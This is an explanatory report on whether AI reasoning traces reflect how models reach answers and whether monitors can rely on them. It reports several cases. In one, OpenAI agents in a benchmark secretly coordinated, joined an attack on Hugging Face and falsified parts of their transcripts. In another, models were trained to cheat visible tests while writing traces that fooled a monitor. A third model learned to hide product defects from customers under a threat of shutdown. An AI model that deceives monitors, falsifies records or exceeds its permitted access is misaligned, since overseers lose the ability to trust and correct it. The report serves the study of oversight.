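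Researchers can test whether a model needs its trace by asking the same question many times with no trace allowed. If the model gives the same answer about as often as it does with a trace, it didn't need the trace, and readers should not assume that the trace records how it reached the answer. A model that fails without its trace needs something in the text, but not necessarily the part that readers find convincing.

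### Several routes lead to the answer

A model can work along several lines at once, but a trace presents only one. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model asked for the square root of 144 might recall that 12 × 12 is 144, run a procedure for square roots, and match the question to similar ones from its training, all at the same time. They cite work by Dutta and colleagues that found parallel pathways to the answer in Llama-2 7B as it reasoned step by step. They acknowledge that results from such small models may not apply to larger ones.

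A trace sometimes contains evidence that the model used something other than the steps it wrote down. In an example that Barez and colleagues take from Arcuschin and colleagues, a model calculated the hypotenuse of a right triangle as 16, then added the correct length, 13, to the other two sides without mentioning the change. Following the written steps would have meant adding 16, so the 13 must have come from somewhere else. A reader can find such a gap by redoing the steps exactly as written, without special access to the model.

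Clean traces are harder to judge, and one of Barez and colleagues' criteria can mislead here. They hold that a statement is irrelevant to the answer if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. This rule fails when the model has two routes to the same answer, because the second can supply the answer when a tester negates a step that the model was using. Changing both routes together would expose the mistake, as it did when researchers altered both copies of a repeated number in a sum.

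### The reader sees a summary or an altered record

GPT, Gemini and the newest Claude models show users only summaries of their reasoning, according to the Redwood replication of the hint tests. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's or Kimi, can read its full reasoning text.

A summary can omit parts of the trace, so a remark missing from the summary may still have been in the trace. Korbak and colleagues point out that making full traces public would let users report problems but would also put pressure on developers to train the traces to look safe. They don't recommend for or against publishing them.

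Someone with access to the raw text can measure what the summary lost. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes two scores from a model judge. Anwar and colleagues use them on a scale from 0 to 4: coverage C, for whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the output, and legibility, which we can call G, for whether a person can follow it. They combine the two as

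monitorability = √(C × G)

so that a text with no coverage scores zero however readable it is. Scoring the raw trace and the summary of the same run would show how much coverage went missing.

A transcript can also be false. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work separately found a way to exchange messages during a hacking benchmark, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts.

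The agents falsified records of their actions but didn't seem to try to change their reasoning. All the false passages the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The investigators looked for subtler ones and found none, but couldn't rule them out because a good forgery is hard to detect. Most of the transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity.

The investigators checked the transcripts against a separate record, the agents' shared message board. They drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they concluded that their set included the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, and a bit over 90 percent of the activity itself. This check is better at detecting missing material than false material.

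The public sees a further reduced version. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim passages of reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed thirty in the public report. The investigators therefore paraphrased others and marked where they weren't sure what the original meant.

### Training rewarded how the trace looks

A developer who finds bad intentions in a model's traces might penalise those traces in training. Baker and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in 2025. As Barez and colleagues describe the result, models learned to write harmless-looking traces while still carrying out the harmful strategy. The penalty removes stated intentions more reliably than it removes the behaviour, so a harmless-looking trace is then very weak evidence that the model is behaving well.

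Anwar and colleagues produced a small model of this kind to repair it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write short programs that pass a set of visible tests while evading a monitor that reads its traces. Hidden tests then showed which programs really worked. The model often described a general solution in its traces but wrote a program that only stored the answers to the visible tests.

For the repair they rewarded traces that carry information about what follows. For each prompt x, the model writes n traces z₁, …, zₙ, each followed by an output, and the reward for pair i is

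rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) [ log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( (1/n) Σ p(oᵢ | x, z_k) ) ]

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output and the sum runs over all n traces. This turns a swap test into a training signal. If an output has probability 0.9 after its own trace and 0.5 on average over the traces, the bracket is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the trace makes no difference, it is zero. A second term penalises changes in what the model outputs after a given trace, which makes it costly to invent a private code.

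| Model | Programs that cheat | Programs that work | Cheats the monitor catches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After the repair | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| After a reward for longer traces | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Rewarding length produced traces about as long as the repair did, so length explains little of the improvement. The monitor still missed more than 60 percent of the remaining cheats.

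When Anwar and colleagues swapped traces between the two models, most of the gain in working programs came with the traces. The evasive model could already write correct code when given a trace that led to it. It therefore relied considerably on its traces even while using them to mislead the monitor, and it would have scored well on a test that measured only reliance.

Traces can become harder to monitor even when training doesn't grade their content. Anwar and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Haskins and colleagues, who taught GPT-OSS-120B to conceal product defects from customers and then trained it on documents about a monitor that reads traces and a threat of shutdown. The model's strategy became harder to read, although nothing rewarded or punished the traces. When Anwar and colleagues reproduced this, the model denied a real defect in 55.6 percent of cases, and a monitor caught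 39.5 percent of those denials. They also cite work by Hadida and colleagues (2026) in which training only on outputs led to hidden reasoning that spread to new tasks. Rewarding short traces does less damage: 200 steps of such training lowered GPT-OSS-120B's monitorability score on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48.

OpenAI tries to avoid training on traces, according to Wijk and colleagues. Yet *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model is less monitorable than earlier ones. TNW (2026) adds that when Astra tried to evade oversight, its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The decline alone doesn't show whether the cause is indirect training pressure on the traces or the model's ability to do more without writing a trace.

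A reader can ask the developer what the training rewarded, but the experiment by Haskins and colleagues shows that the answer "we never graded the traces" is only partly reassuring. It's better to give the model tasks with a hidden answer key, as in the programming study, and count how often a monitor that reads only the trace catches the cases that the key exposes.

### The input lies outside familiar territory

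Training shapes how a model's traces relate to its answers on the inputs it includes, but that relation may not hold on other inputs. The small models trained on mazes and arithmetic wrote more invalid traces as problems grew beyond their usual length. That is evidence about whether the traces were valid, not whether the models used them, and a harder problem can make a trace both less correct and more necessary for reaching the answer.

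In a more direct comparison, Anwar and colleagues shortened GPT-OSS-120B's traces, applied their repair on a set of science questions, and measured how much of the lost monitorability returned. Their monitorability score is only a judge's grade of the text. The repair recovered 56 percent of the loss on questions from the same collection, but 42 percent on a broad set of examination questions and 24 percent on competition mathematics.

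The same problem is larger for agents. Korbak and colleagues note that faithfulness tests typically use simple question answering, while the people who most want to trust a trace are often watching an agent work for hours with tools. The only reliable way to check whether the results hold for agents is to rerun the tests on agent tasks. Testers can also make the tasks longer or stranger in stages to see where the results begin to change, which is more useful than a single average across all tasks.

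### The work happens in filler or in vectors

The words in a trace may matter less than the number of tokens. Each extra token, even a dot, lets the model run its layers at one more position before it answers. Pfau and colleagues showed in 2024 that models could use such filler to solve problems they had previously failed, particularly after training with dense supervision. Ordinary models of the time could not. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* reports that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from it, which agrees with what Lanham and colleagues found.

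Recent models do gain from extra text before the answer. On the same 907 problems, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45 to 51 percent when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the problem and its answer. Accuracy was 50 percent with rows of dots, and 51 percent with either meaningless Latin or several repetitions of the problem. The prompt described the numbers as extra space for working, but calling them distractors, with extra space to *forget* the problem, made practically no difference. This suggests that the model didn't simply try harder because of the description. Much of the gain could still come from arithmetic, since these problems contain a lot of it.

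Filler can help to separate two benefits of a trace:

accuracy with trace − accuracy without = (trace − filler) + (filler − without)

Opus 4.5 gains 46 percentage points from reasoning. Filler tokens with no content provide 6 of those points, about an eighth, leaving 40. This split is rough, because the model had up to 12,000 tokens for reasoning and much less filler, and very long filler often made results worse. It still suggests that most of the benefit on these problems depends on what the model writes.

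Filler tokens that someone else supplies give the model more positions for parallel work. They don't carry results from the upper layers back to the bottom layer, so the longest chain of dependent operations is still the model's L layers. A longer calculation in which each result feeds the next would still have to go through tokens that the model chooses.

Korbak and colleagues describe research on latent reasoning, in which a model reasons in internal vectors and doesn't have to put each step into words. Such a model can carry out a far longer chain of operations than an ordinary model can in one forward pass, without displaying any of it. It could still display a fluent trace, but editing the words would not change the vectors.

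A tester can check whether the current model uses filler by rerunning the filler test of Lanham and colleagues on it. For latent reasoning, the tester has to intervene on what the system carries forward between steps, which the developer must first disclose.

### Reading a motive in 1,300 transcripts

Several of these conditions occurred together in the Hugging Face investigation. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI with access to the raw reasoning, and concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the benchmark scored its tasks, and less at stealing answers. Many tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and the agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any solution they had reached improperly.

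The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, so AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. These readers examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and labelled the motives each expressed, with more than one label allowed.

| Motive found in the reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
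| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These labels hardly show which motive was decisive, since 97 agents fall under one heading and 89 under the next. When the AI readers had to pick a primary motive, they chose understanding the scorer for about 60 percent of agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30 percent. The investigators think the choice between these two motives was often ambiguous, and they had no time to inspect the labels carefully.

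The investigators also report that the AI agents doing the reading made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an account of a plainly deceptive act did not make clear that the act was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also supplied about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

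Some of the support for their conclusion comes from the agents' circumstances. The agents had already found a way to produce the expected answers, and many were confident that their own tasks were impossible. They had little use for an answer key, but they still had to get past a scorer that might reject their answers. This argument would hold up fairly well even if we distrusted everything the agents wrote about their reasons.

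The account of the agents' motives comes from reading and classifying their traces, and no experiment tested it. The investigators could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. With access, someone could have restarted similar agents in a sealed environment and told half of them that nobody would check how they had obtained their answers. This was true, since OpenAI had never used the scorer that the agents feared. If fear of the scorer drove the attack, the agents told this should have shown much less interest in Hugging Face.

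Aditya and Gerson ran experiments of this type in a 2026 study of "model forensics" on the Alignment Forum. They read traces to form hypotheses about a model's motive, then tested those hypotheses by changing the prompt or the environment. In one scenario, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. The model found a legal review in the company's files, which revealed that the main client was using the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed its concerns in the email in 65 percent of runs. Its traces suggested many possible reasons, including ethics, legal duty and protecting the investors.

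| Version of the scenario | Runs with disclosure |
|---|---|
| Original | 65% |
| Surveillance material replaced with mundane content | 0% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Several suspected motives removed together | about 3% |

Removing the ethical content had about three times the effect of any other single change, but ethics was not the reason the model cited most often. Counting the reasons in the text would therefore have ranked their effects incorrectly. The labels in the Hugging Face case are also counts of stated reasons, so they could be misleading in the same way.

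The experiments also complicated the ethical explanation. When the content was held constant, the model disclosed its concerns in 88 percent of emails to the company's board, 29 percent to a reporter, 23 percent to a regulator and 11 percent to landlords. Aditya and Gerson argue that a model motivated purely by ethics would have disclosed more evenly, and they infer that the recipient's financial stake matters. Another possible explanation is that a board is the normal place to raise such a concern.

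Aditya and Gerson acknowledge the method's main weakness, that it can be hard to know what an edit to the prompt has actually changed. For example, removing the ethical content may also make the legal review less alarming to an investor. Part of the 30-point drop could then come from concern for the investors' money. Separating that from concern for the victims would require another version of the file that removed only the victims and kept the financial danger.
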